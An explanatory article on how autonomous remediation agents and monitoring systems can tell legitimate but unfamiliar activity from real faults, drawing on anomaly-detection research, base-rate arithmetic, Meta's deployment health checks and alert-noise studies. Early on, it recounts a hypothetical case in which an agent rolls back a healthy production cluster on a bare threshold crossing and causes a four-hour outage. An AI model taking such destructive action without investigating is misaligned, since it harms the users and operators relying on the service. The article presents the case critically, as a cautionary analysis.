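# How autonomous remediation agents can tell unfamiliar but legitimate events from real faults

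## Alerts, faults and legitimate surprises

An autonomous remediation agent is software that investigates alerts about a computer system and can change the running system to restore service. It might restart a program, return a release to its previous version (a rollback) or route traffic away from a failing machine. Such agents are a recent branch of AIOps, the use of machine learning and other AI in running IT systems, and many of the newer ones rely on large language models. They must distinguish faults, which are defects or failures that harm the service or will harm it if left alone, from activity that only looks like a fault. This is hardest with novel benign events, which are legitimate activity that the agent has not encountered before and that needs no repair. A first-time batch job, a product launch or planned maintenance can produce readings that resemble a breakdown, and an unneeded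 repair can itself cause an outage.

Sayali Patil describes a hypothetical case of this kind in VentureBeat's *Intent-based chaos testing is designed for when AI behaves confidently and wrongly*. An agent flags an anomaly score of 0.87 on a cluster of machines that serve real users, above its response threshold of 0.75. It has permission to use the rollback service, so it rolls the cluster back and causes a four-hour outage. The cluster had no fault. The high score came from a scheduled batch job, a program that processes a large body of data in one run, which the agent had never encountered. The scenario isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the accompanying log shows how the agent made its decision. It had 62% of the context it should have had, and its only reasoning was that the score exceeded the threshold.

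### From telemetry to repair

Suppose the job was a company's first quarterly billing run and it saturated a database. The first signs would appear in telemetry, which consists of the metrics, logs and traces that a system produces about its own behaviour. A metric is a measurement, such as processor load, usually taken at fixed intervals. A log entry records one event, and a trace follows one request through the services that handle it.

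Monitoring software turns some of this into alerts. *FIXME*, a 2021 IBM paper by Hwang, Shwartz and colleagues, defines an event as a sign that something notable has happened, such as the release of a new version or the exhaustion of memory. An alert is a record of an event that indicates a fault condition and calls for attention now or later. An incident is a reduction in service quality driven by one or more alerts. By these definitions, the billing run should produce an event but no alert. A rule that checks only database load cannot tell whether an event indicates a fault, so the mistake occurs before any agent starts work.

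Diagnosis then has to work backwards from visible signs to their cause. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) strictly defines a fault as a condition that can produce incorrect behaviour, an error as the resulting incorrect internal state, a symptom as the observable sign of an error, and a failure as a departure of the delivered service from its specification. In the survey's example, growing memory use makes a program stall while it reclaims memory, payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic raises delays until the service misses its objective. An engineer who saw only the heavy traffic could not tell this fault from a successful sale, which can also increase traffic.

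A second survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), lists the stages of the work as detection, triage, diagnosis, mitigation and learning after the incident, which often happen out of order. It adds that sound diagnosis uses tests to rule out weaker explanations instead of settling for a convincing story. For the billing run, "the database is failing" is a convincing story, but an agent could rule it out by looking up which program is sending the queries and who scheduled it.

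*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, a remediation agent in use at Google. When it receives an alert, it runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a root cause and selects a mitigation. It then waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops; if the incident continues, it investigates again and forms a new plan. When it cannot find a root cause, or the case lies outside its safe operating limits, it hands the case and its investigation history to an engineer.

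The waiting step is a weak way to catch an agent that has mistaken a novel benign event for a fault. If an agent kills the billing run, the load falls, the alert clears and the loop ends as though the repair had worked. The same would happen if the agent did something irrelevant and the job finished on its own. A cleared alert shows that the symptom has gone, but not that there was ever a fault. Google also compares the agent's actions afterwards with the responses its engineers consider ideal, which could expose the mistake, but only after the agent has killed the job.

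The monitoring software may raise an alert when there is no fault. The agent may then make a separate error, over-diagnosis, by naming a fault in a healthy system. An agent that investigates well can recover from the false alert, but in Patil's scenario the agent did not try to.

### Novelty and harm

Whether an event is new to the agent and whether it harms the service are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur.

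| | Benign | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A nightly backup raises disk load at its usual hour | A disk drive fails in the way that earlier drives did |
| **Novel** | The first quarterly billing run saturates a database | A new release carries a bug that testing missed and no past incident resembles |

Much anomaly detection measures only the first of the two. It usually learns the distribution of normal data and flags whatever is improbable under it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of improbable data. An anomaly comes from a different process, an outlier is a rare draw from the normal one, and a novelty comes from a new region of the normal process as that process changes. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of the rare LaPerm breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. Analysts are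 often looking for anomalies and often discard outliers as noise, while novelties require updating the model. All three can get equally high improbability scores. If the 0.87 in Patil's scenario was such a score, it measured difference from past data and carried no information about damage. Conversely, a memory leak that was already present when the detector learned what was normal may score low while it degrades the service.

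Papapanagiotou and colleagues make the same complaint from practical experience. They write that statistical anomalies in noisy production metrics do not always correspond to an effect on users, largely because the metrics contain no information about user intent, and that it is easy to misread a new feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic as a failure.

In June 2009, as reports spread that Michael Jackson had been taken ill and then died, so many people searched for news that Google News treated the surge as an attack. Its automatic defence blocked legitimate searches. Krazit, in *Google Thought Jackson Traffic Was Attack*, reports that some users got an error page with a message that their query resembled automated requests from a virus or spyware. The mistake lasted about 25 minutes, according to NDTV's *Google mistakes Jackson queries for attack* (2009).

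Familiar benign activity also sets off alarms. *CAPMix* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in performance indicators, names two routine causes: canary deployment, in which engineers first try a new version on a small share of machines, and auto-scaling, in which a service adds or removes machines as demand changes. *AlertGuardian* (2026) examines an internet company with more than 200 distinct systems, where many alerts recur every day with nothing wrong, typically because someone has set a threshold so low that normal fluctuation crosses it. An agent with a record of past alerts can use it as evidence in these cases, since the same pattern has come and gone harmlessly before. The first billing run has no such record, so the evidence has to come from another source, such as a change calendar (a record of planned changes and maintenance windows) or another context feed, meaning any source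 of information outside telemetry about what the organization is doing.

An approved event can still cause harm. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* defines an incident as service behaviour that violates or credibly threatens an operational objective, so if the billing run slows the checkout page until customers give up, that is an incident. Someone should then slow the job down or move it to another hour, even though the finance department approved it. An event is benign only if it is legitimate and needs no repair, and a calendar entry can show only that it is legitimate.

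### The labels that security teams use

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks, have a more developed vocabulary for alarms than IT operations. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several language-model agents sort security alerts. Each alert is either actionable, meaning it should become an incident, or falls into one of four non-actionable classes. These classes match the labels for closing incidents in Microsoft's documentation for Sentinel, its security-monitoring product, where an analyst must choose a label before closing any incident. The last two columns of the table below apply the labels to IT operations.

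| Label | Meaning in security | A counterpart in IT operations | What needs attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Suspicious activity | A failing disk | The system |
| Benign positive | Suspicious but expected | The billing run | The agent's knowledge of planned work |
| False positive, logic | A flawed detection rule | A threshold below the ordinary daily peak | The rule |
| False positive, data | Errors in the data | A collector loses half its readings, so traffic seems to halve | The data feed |
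| Undetermined | Insufficient evidence | A spike that ends before anyone finds its cause | More evidence, or a person's judgement |

Before 2020, an analyst closing a Sentinel incident could only label it a true or false positive. Munoz (2020), in *What's New*, explains that Microsoft added the longer list of labels to help customers tune their rules and measure the quality of their alerts. The last column of the table shows why two labels were too few for that. When Klongkaew (2023), in *I would like an explanation on Sentinel's case closure*, asked what the labels mean, the Microsoft employee Marilee Turscak gave the example of a benign positive in which someone raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change. The team would usually want to know about that. The rule is working, and loosening it to stop the alert would also hide an intruder who did the same thing.

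These terms are used less consistently than the table suggests. Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics suspicious activity guide*, written for an older product, reserves "false positive" for activity that did not happen. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues use it for benign activity wrongly judged to be an attack. They call a correctly matched event with a business justification a "benign trigger", and these made up about half the alerts at the centre they studied. Microsoft is also inconsistent in its own usage. Its guide to handling false positives in Sentinel includes intentional security scans from known addresses, which would be benign positives under Microsoft's own labels for closing incidents. On the same page, Microsoft notes that maintenance work can trigger alerts that would be true incidents outside the maintenance period. A rule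 based only on the signal cannot separate those two cases, however much it is refined, because the signal is the same in both.

A field study shows how much context changes the task. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 employees of a European security centre six cases drawn from its real alarms. In one case, an internal server's scheduled vulnerability scan had produced 15 alerts and 2,034 logged events over four hours. The researchers rated this case trivial for anyone with the context, which included an asset database identifying the server's role, and relevant for anyone without it. Across all six cases, the employees correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual root cause.

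CORTEX also scored higher on whether an alert was actionable (F1 of 0.82) than on which non-actionable class it belonged to (0.69). F1 penalises both missed cases and wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because choosing among four classes is harder than choosing between two. Moosmann and colleagues' study was also limited to a single centre. Still, the reason for a false alarm matters to an agent that keeps a memory of its cases. The agent would make the same decision tonight whether the database is always noisy or finance was running its quarterly bills, but the two explanations lead to different decisions next time.

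### Why most alarms can be false when the detector is good

Monitoring software checks for faults far more often than faults occur, and this alone can make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about security alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and it applies directly to fault alarms.

Take a system that runs 100,000 checks a day, 10 of which coincide with a real fault. The detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the healthy checks. It will then raise 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true alarms a day and 0.001 × 99,990, or about 100, false ones. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real, writing F for a fault and A for an alarm:

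P(F | A) = P(F) · P(A | F) / [P(F) · P(A | F) + P(not F) · P(A | not F)]

= (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

About 9% of the alarms are real. "False" here means any alarm not caused by a fault, including benign positives and alarms caused by bad rules or bad data.

Better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught every fault would still leave it at about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises it to about 50%, and another tenfold cut raises it to about 91%. Axelsson found the same effect with a million audit records a day and two intrusions that each touched ten records. With perfect detection, two thirds of alarms were real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and around 2% were real at 1 in 1,000. Both sets of inputs are assumptions, and real checks are not independent, since a product launch can trip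 hundreds of them within a minute. These figures don't show what measured systems achieve, but the share depends on the false-alarm rate wherever faults are rare.

By the same calculation, the odds of a fault after an alarm are 9.9 to 100, or roughly 1 to 10. To be 90% sure of a fault, an agent needs odds of 9 to 1, so it must find further evidence that is about 90 times more likely if there is a fault than if there is none. Reading the same database metric again adds almost no evidence, since the billing run and a real fault would both keep it high. A failed query from a customer's session would be some evidence of a fault, while a job scheduler entry for the billing run would be strong evidence against one.

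When an alarm pages a person, that person is supposed to find the missing evidence about whether the fault is real. The hundred false alarms take up that person's attention, and Axelsson expected a security officer facing such a ratio to learn quickly to ignore every alarm. An agent that acts on every alarm does no such checking, so each day it would make about a hundred unneeded changes to working services and only ten useful ones. Each unneeded change can start an outage.

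In the spring of 2026, an update to Microsoft Defender, the security software for Windows, began flagging legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. Computers use these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Writing for DigiCert, Hanspal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, adds that the new rule was a hurried response to a real theft of other certificates and was too broad. On some machines the certificates disappeared from the Windows trust store, and some organizations rebuilt whole systems because they took the alerts for a real infection. A corrected update was meant to restore the certificates automatically.

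Google's AI Operator needs an engineer's approval to apply mitigations for critical operations, where a mistake would do the most harm, but it acts alone on minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't say how many of its mitigations were applied to a healthy service.

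## What monitoring detects and how often it is wrong

A remediation agent usually starts from an alert sent by monitoring software, so what that software measures shapes the agent's first guess. Many monitoring tools compare current readings with a baseline, a record or model of the system's past behavior, and send an alert when the two differ by more than some limit.

### Forecast, residual and threshold

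A simple baseline detector makes a forecast, x̂ₜ, of what a metric should read at time t. The forecast might be the average for the same hour over the past month, or it might come from a neural network. The detector subtracts the forecast from the actual reading, xₜ, to get the residual. It raises an alarm when the residual is large compared with σ, the usual size of its forecasting errors:

alarm if |xₜ − x̂ₜ| > k · σ

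An engineer chooses k, commonly 3. Suppose a database normally runs at 40% load in the early morning, σ is 5 points, and the first quarterly billing run pushes the load to 95%. The residual is 55 points, or 11σ, far above the threshold of 15 points. Now suppose another service leaks memory, its memory use grows by half a percentage point a day, and σ is again 5 points. A forecast that averages the previous seven days lags four days behind the growth, so the residual stays near 2 points, or 0.4σ. After 100 days, memory use has risen by 50 points without an alarm. The billing run is harmless and the leak will eventually crash the service, but the formula measures only how unusual a reading is.

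Other detectors compare shapes instead of single readings. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, describe a method that cuts a metric's history into short segments and scores each new segment by its distance from known normal patterns:

score(T) = Σ wᵢ · d(Nᵢ, T)

Here T is the new segment, Nᵢ is a normal pattern, wᵢ reflects how often that pattern has occurred, and d measures distance. The choice of d affects which segments count as rare. One common version rescales every segment to the same average and spread, so it compares only shapes, and a day on which traffic doubles at every hour looks normal. Another version removes only the average, so the doubled day stands out. For each dataset, Park and colleagues use whichever version performs better on validation data.

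Rarity is an even less reliable sign of harm in cloud services, because engineers build them to tolerate faults. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied alerts at Huawei Cloud. They point out that low-level indicators such as processor load have no definite effect on the quality that customers see, since other machines can take over from an overloaded one. Of the 18 engineers they surveyed, 13 said that badly set or outdated alert rules have a high impact on diagnosis.

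A test with known anomalies shows how badly a single detector can perform. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) used a testbed at the University of Stuttgart where four small driverless vehicles park themselves with the help of seven backend services. They recorded each service's processor and memory use every second and injected sudden spikes, gradual drifts and degraded service. The best of seven standard detectors found 60% of the injected anomalies, but only about 6% of its flags were correct. Another detector found 1% of the anomalies, and 41% of its flags were correct.

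The researchers then trained a model to pick a detector for each service. Its F1 was 0.69, compared with at most 0.11 for any single detector applied to every service. About three in ten of its flags were still false, even though it had been trained on labelled examples from the same testbed.

### When normal changes

Concept drift is a lasting change in what normal data look like. A new release might make every request take less computation, or a large customer might move its whole business onto the service. A detector that keeps the old baseline will raise false alarms indefinitely, but one that updates its baseline too readily will come to treat faults as normal, as the seven-day average did with the memory leak.

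Park and colleagues use the term "drift-anomaly ambiguity" for the difficulty of telling a change in a system's normal behavior (drift) from an anomaly. While a system drifts from one normal pattern to another, its readings mix features of both and match neither, so they score like anomalies. A fault that recurs at regular intervals can also resemble the start of a new normal pattern. The researchers regard this ambiguity as inherent wherever drift and anomalies occur together. In one of their examples, a person with a heart-rhythm disorder goes from standing to running. The heart trace changes for a healthy reason, and an irregular rhythm that starts during the run has to be judged against a normal trace for running.

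Another of their examples is rainfall in Wabush, a town in Newfoundland. Heavy rain is frequent there in August but rare over the whole record, so methods that count frequency across the whole record flag it every summer. Such a detector may also keep flagging a quarterly billing run, because even after several years the run accounts for only a few hours in thousands.

The anomaly detection method AnDri stores normal patterns and treats only recently seen ones as active. It compares each new segment of data with the active patterns. If recent data match none of the stored patterns, it looks for a cluster of similar segments within a recent window. If the cluster is large enough, AnDri adds it as a new normal pattern and records a drift. Otherwise, it labels the segment an anomaly for the time being. AnDri matched or beat eight other methods on six real datasets, with its largest gains on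 single metrics that have short-lived, recurring normal patterns.

Whether the method treats a segment as anomalous can depend on how far away it looks for similar segments. In an example from the paper, six segments follow the patterns A, A, B, C, C, A. If the clustering step compares only immediate neighbours, it leaves the last A on its own and discards it as anomalous, even though the first two segments have the same pattern, but if it compares segments up to four places apart, it groups all three A segments. The researchers added a correction step that recovers such missed groupings without the extra computation of a wide search.

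AnDri uses repetition to decide whether a pattern is a new normal. In the first minutes of the first billing run, nothing has repeated, so AnDri treats the run as an anomaly. If the run holds the database at full load for six hours, it produces many similar segments, and AnDri may accept them as a new normal pattern. But a database stuck in a deadlock for six hours could produce equally regular readings. Waiting therefore helps a remediation agent separate brief disturbances from lasting changes, but not tell whether a lasting change is a legitimate job or a fault.

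In the vehicle study, Weiß and colleagues installed a real software update that included changes to how the services schedule work. Before the update, the processor load of the service that manages parking spots had stayed between 22% and 52%. Afterwards, it often dropped to zero and at other times approached 100%. An engineer who saw only that load data might reasonably conclude that the service kept crashing.

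Three statistical tests watched for drift, each sensitive to a different kind of change:

- The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the old average, so it responds to a sustained shift.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full spread of values in two consecutive windows. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the researchers set the limit at 0.15.
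- A test based on Mahalanobis distance counts readings that are unusual in combination, given how the measurements normally vary together.

The system raised a drift alarm only when all three tests agreed, which happened about 600 seconds after the update. This rule guards against tests that are close to their limits in ordinary conditions. For instance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was already 0.1475 before the update and rose to 0.2234 after it.

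Requiring all three tests to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real drifts. If the tests were independent and each gave a false alarm in 5% of quiet periods, all three would do so together in 0.05³, or about 0.01%, of those periods. But if each caught 90% of real drifts, all three would catch the same drift only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The alarm also has to wait for the slowest test. Real tests that read the same data are not independent, so in practice requiring agreement reduces both false alarms and detections by less than this.

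Ten minutes is a long time for an agent that can restart a service in seconds. After the update, the anomaly detector's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.52, with more false alarms and more missed anomalies. Retraining, which an operator had to start, raised it to 0.65 on the new data. The study covers one update on one testbed, so the ten-minute figure may not hold for other systems. It also did not measure how often the three tests would agree by mistake over months of normal running.

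The drift alarm also did not indicate whether the change was legitimate. The researchers knew it was legitimate because they had installed the update themselves. Their labels show how much this distinction depends on intent, because one of the three kinds of fault they injected was a gradual drift.

### Comparing changed machines with unchanged ones

Operators often decide when an update happens and which machines receive it first, and this gives them a better baseline than the past. After a canary deployment has tried a change on a few machines, the process may continue the rollout, reverse it or alert a person, according to *Canary Analysis* (2018), an article hosted on Google's site for reliability engineers. Comparable machines without the change serve as a control group, because they show what the same hour looks like without it. The usual calculation is:

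effect = (changed after − changed before) − (control after − control before)

Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. As freeCodeCamp's *Why AB Testing Breaks in AI Rollouts and How to Fix It* explains, the control group's trend stands in for what the changed group would have done without the change. Suppose the changed machines normally run at level a and the control machines at level b. A traffic spike adds s to both groups, and the update adds e to the changed group only. Then:

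effect = [(a + s + e) − a] − [(b + s) − b] = (s + e) − s = e

The spike cancels out, and so does any permanent difference between the groups. The table shows an example using processor load, where a product launch sends extra traffic to every machine during the rollout.

| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed machines | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Control machines | 44% | 69% | 25 points |

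A before-and-after comparison attributes all 30 points to the update, which would probably trigger a rollback. Comparing the two groups in the "after" column shows a gap of only 1 point, which misses most of the update's effect because the changed machines started 4 points lower. The double difference puts the effect at 5 points.

The cancellation works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, a condition called parallel trends. Suppose traffic doubles, taking the updated machines from 20% to 40% and the busier control machines from 40% to 80%. The formula then gives 20 − 40 = −20 points for an update that had no effect. Comparing ratios instead of differences fixes this case, since both groups doubled. It does not help if the groups serve different customers and a traffic spike reaches only one of them.

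### Meta's Service Health Checker

Meta runs a system of this kind on every code and configuration change that enters production. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called the Service Health Checker, which covers thousands of internal services. Each change goes first to a few machines or a small region and then spreads in phases, with checks along the way.

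1. The team that owns a service writes a query for a metric, such as the share of requests that fail. The query is a template with blanks for the machines that received the change and the machines in the control group. The deployment system fills in the blanks at each phase, so the same query works for 1% of the machines or for a whole region.
2. The Service Health Checker and the deployment system choose a control group from machines that have not received the change.
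3. After a set waiting period, the checker fetches the data and applies the team's thresholds. A static threshold might require errors to stay below 1%, while a comparison threshold limits the gap between the changed group and the control group. The team can also allow a certain fraction of readings to fall outside the limits, and it can specify what happens if data are missing.
4. The checker returns a verdict to the deployment pipeline.
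5. If the check fails, most pipelines return the changed machines to the previous version. Some pause and call an engineer instead. The owners receive the name of the failing check, the metric and a link to a dashboard.

The Service Health Checker calculates a single difference rather than the double difference. It compares the changed group with the control group over the same period if the service runs on many machines, and the period after the change with an earlier one if it runs on a single machine. In the product-launch example, the first comparison would give 1 point and the second 30 points. KL and colleagues still found comparison thresholds more useful than static ones for slow regressions and traffic-dependent problems, because daily cycles, weekly cycles and spikes affect both groups.

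The design suits automatic repair in one respect, because its rollback reverses only the change in question, on the machines that had just received it. A mistaken rollback therefore causes a delay but rarely an outage. Patil's fictional agent, by contrast, rolled back a whole production cluster because of a batch job that no release had caused.

### Where control groups fail

There is no control group when a company pushes a configuration change everywhere at once, or when a service runs on a single machine. The billing run is a harder case because it isn't a software change, and it loads one particular database that may have no close equivalent. Radio networks have a related problem, since two masts rarely have the same surroundings. *RANalyzer* (2026), a paper on evaluating software for such networks, notes that an earlier control-group method needed similar, unchanged sites to make its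 predictions. RANalyzer instead uses measurements of the environment directly, so it needs no control group.

Comparison with a control group can also miss a fault that affects both groups. If the new version sends slow queries to a database that both groups use, both slow down, and much of the slowdown disappears from the measured difference between them. Meta's system partly addresses this by also running the checks of services that depend on the changed service or that it depends on. It finds these services by looking for correlations in past data.

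Very small groups give erratic results. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019), which describes work at Microsoft's Azure cloud, explains that this happens because nobody observes a system's true failure rate, only an estimate from limited data. If 1% of requests normally fail and the first phase of a rollout handles 200, the expected number of failures is 2, but there is about a 14% chance of seeing 4 or more, which would look like a doubled error rate. With 20,000 requests, the expected number is 200, and a chance doubling is practically impossible. Meta lets teams skip a check on the smallest groups for this reason, though a fault that appears in the first phase may then reach more machines before a check catches it.

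Running more checks makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless release goes through 30 independent checks and each has a 1% chance of failing by accident, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

Another difficulty is that some changes are supposed to move the metric. A release that keeps more data in memory to answer requests faster will raise memory use. A correct comparison with the control group will show that the release caused the rise, but somebody still has to decide whether the rise is acceptable. Meta lets teams make a rollout depend on service-level indicators, which measure what the service delivers, such as the share of requests that succeed. If memory use rises as intended and requests keep succeeding, the indicator gives no reason to stop the rollout. The memory check may still fail unless its owner knew about the change and adjusted the limit.

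### How Meta reduced its false positives

Meta's checks originally failed too many healthy releases. KL and colleagues name three recurring causes: thresholds that ordinary fluctuations could cross, groups too small to give a steady reading, and unreliable services elsewhere that the release's own team could not fix. Engineers stopped investigating failures when most turned out to be false, and each unnecessary pause or rollback lengthened the release queue.

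To find the bad checks, Meta built a daily process that labels each verdict as a true or false positive. It combines the verdicts with what happened to each deployment afterwards, explicit evidence such as an engineer's decision on an alert, and indirect evidence such as whether the team tried the same change again after a rollback.

Indirect labels take little effort to collect but can be wrong. A team might retry a release that contains an intermittent fault, and the process could then count a correct rollback as a false positive. If a team abandons a healthy release after a mistaken rollback, the process may count that rollback as correct. Explicit labels can also be wrong, as some judgements were in the field study by Moosmann and colleagues.

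The company-wide false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% over one year. Two senior engineers then independently classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the automatic labels understated the rate by 0.5%. KL and colleagues don't define the rate's denominator, but since the engineers sampled failures, the rate is presumably the share of failed checks that were false. If so, 13 or 14 of the 500 failures would be false, and chance alone would often shift that count by 3 or 4. The check therefore supports a low rate, but the sample is too small to measure it to within half a percentage point.

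If that reading is right, about 97% of failed checks at Meta indicate a real problem, compared with 9% of alarms in the earlier base-rate example. Much of the gap is probably because faults are more common just after a change than at a random moment, which raises the base rate, and because the control group removes many false alarms that traffic would otherwise cause. An agent that handles alerts at all hours has neither advantage for most of its work.

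Several measures contributed to the fall. A catalogue showed owners which of their checks performed badly, and a testing tool replayed proposed checks against 30 days of past data, including known incidents. Meta also improved the default checks, which mattered a great deal because most teams never changed them. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours brought more checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards did.

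KL and colleagues warn that a check so loose that it never fails will catch no faults. They estimate recall, the share of real faults caught, for individual checks, but they don't report how it changed over the year. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from checks missing more real faults.

### Counting alerts in large clouds

In the older Huawei study, reported in 2022, Yang and colleagues investigated what makes alerts unhelpful. They examined more than 4 million alerts that 2,010 alert rules produced over two years. They looked for problems in the 30% of rules whose alerts took longest to handle, and in any hour when one region produced more than 200 alerts. Experienced engineers reviewed the candidates, and the researchers surveyed 18 engineers about the results.

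The researchers identified six harmful alert patterns. Four concern individual alerts: vague names, misleading severity levels, badly set or outdated rules, and alerts that vanish quickly or switch on and off. The other two concern groups of alerts: the same alert repeating for hours, and one failure setting off alerts in every service that depends on it. In one five-hour storm of 2,751 alerts, about 30% of each hour's alerts were the same lowest-severity warning about the number of processes in a traffic-balancing program.

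The engineers also had written procedures for handling each alert, of the kind a remediation agent might follow. Only 4 of the 18 found these procedures helpful, and every engineer with more than three years' experience said they were of limited help. For example, the procedure for high processor load on a web server lists a high workload as a possible cause. Either a fault or a successful sale can produce a high workload, so the engineer still has to find out which is happening.

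The study could not produce an overall false-positive rate because the researchers deliberately selected slow and crowded cases. These cases give little indication of how common false alarms are among all 4 million alerts.

*AlertGuardian* reports more recent numbers from four systems at an internet company, covering games, office software, media and education. In nine days they produced about 10.7 million alerts and 618 recorded incidents, or roughly 17,000 alerts per incident. Oversensitive thresholds cause everyday alerts, and many other alerts arrive on a schedule, such as a nightly surge when one machine restarts as planned.

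The paper's filter learns which alerts tend to fire together. The researchers add an artificial alert that fires every minute, and the filter treats real alerts that closely resemble it as noise. They trained the filter on six days of data and tested it on the other three, where it removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts. A much simpler method that kept only high-severity alerts removed 84% to 85%, so the percentage removed is not very informative. In live use on the games system, the filter's F1 for retaining critical alerts was 0.92.

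This filter removes familiar noise but offers little protection against novel benign events. Alerts from the first billing run would be rare, so the filter would tend to pass them on as important. It might also discard alerts that a real fault had been triggering constantly since before the training data began. Six days of training data would not reliably include even a weekly job.

In a later stage, a language model reads the remaining alerts with internal documents and past incident tickets, and decides whether anyone needs to act. On the games system, its decisions agreed with the incident reports 98.5% of the time. Without the documents and tickets, agreement fell to 86.5%. The comparison used only one system, but it suggests that much of the information needed to tell a fault from harmless activity is not in the alerts.

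The system also proposed 1,174 changes to alert rules, and engineers accepted 375. They accepted 158 of 194 proposals to merge duplicate rules, but only 30 of 285 proposals based on time, such as silencing alerts during maintenance or at a daily peak. The researchers say time-based conditions often fail when workloads vary. A rule that silences alerts during a nightly 2 a.m. restart will also hide a real crash at that time, and it stops working if someone moves the restart to 3 a.m. Using a record of planned restarts instead of a fixed time would avoid at least the second problem.

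### Alarms from legitimate activity

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres about security alarms. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers concluded that most of the alarms behind it were benign triggers, which are correct matches on legitimate activity. In the survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produce false positives. One respondent said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

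One team in the interviews had such an alarm when it noticed a flood of ICMP traffic, the control messages that computers use to test connections, and could not explain it. The networking team, which sat next to them, could not explain it either. The traffic came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling anyone. Like the first billing run, the activity was new, legitimate and absent from every record the analysts had.

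Another analyst had a customer that sold a piece of furniture with a name like "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes a table. Attackers try to run such commands by typing them into web forms, so every sale set off the alarm for this attack. The analyst could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would trigger it in the same way.

Analysts often complained about missing information on network changes. In the survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with these changes is difficult but necessary for diagnosing alerts. One interviewee described asking customers why a server had gone quiet, and the customers then had to find out whether they had changed it. Some analysts also report almost anything suspicious because they work for outside providers that could be fined or look incompetent if they missed an attack.

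False alarms also make organizations reluctant to let software act alone. Before thieves stole customers' card data from the retailer Target in 2013, the company's new detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm, which staff did not act on. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues write that this is common because most security centres don't trust their alarms enough to risk an automatic action that disrupts the business.

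Interviews with 21 people can reveal causes but cannot measure how common they are. In their security study, Yang and colleagues, a different group from the Huawei researchers, counted alerts at a US supercomputing centre. The benign triggers mentioned earlier made up about half of the roughly 14.4 million network alerts between 2020 and 2022. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 24% remained unexplained. Only 0.01% of the full dataset of 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 related to successful attacks.

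Security tests by outside firms caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers. Failures in the monitoring tool's own logging caused another 2.6 million, and websites that partner organizations legitimately hosted at the centre caused most of the rest. Two of the centre's analysts helped the researchers write rules to identify benign triggers. The rules labelled an alert as a benign trigger only on clear evidence, so the true share of benign triggers is probably higher.

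The work also uncovered gaps in the centre's own knowledge. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test a defence and had never documented. Other departments ran scanners without properly informing the security team. The people responsible for the network could not always recognize their own organization's activity, and an agent with access only to their records would do no better.

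### Why the rates are not comparable

The same system can have several correct "false-positive rates", depending on what is counted. Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases, 50 of which contain faults, and its checks fail 40 of the faulty releases and 10 of the healthy ones. Then 20% of the failures are false (10 of 50), while about 1% of the healthy releases fail (10 of 950). If each false failure sends 30 repeated alerts and each true one sends 5, then 60% of the alerts are false (300 of 500).

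| Study | Reported figure | Share of what | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL and colleagues | 2.7% false | Presumably failed health checks | Automatic labels, with 500 cases checked by engineers |
| *AlertGuardian* | 93.8–95.5% removed | All alerts, including repeats | The filter's own output |
| Alahmadi and colleagues | 99% false | One centre's alarms | One analyst's estimate |
| Yang and colleagues (security) | At least 49% benign triggers | Network alerts, 2020–2022 | Rules written with two analysts |
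| Weiß and colleagues | 94% false | Flags from the best single detector | Anomalies the researchers injected |

Meta's checks run during rollouts, when someone has just made a known change, whereas a security centre monitors an open network around the clock. Like the security sources discussed earlier, the studies also differ in whether they count legitimate activity as false positives. AlertGuardian's 95% covers all the alerts it removed, including duplicates and routine noise, so it does not mean that 95% of alerts were mistaken.

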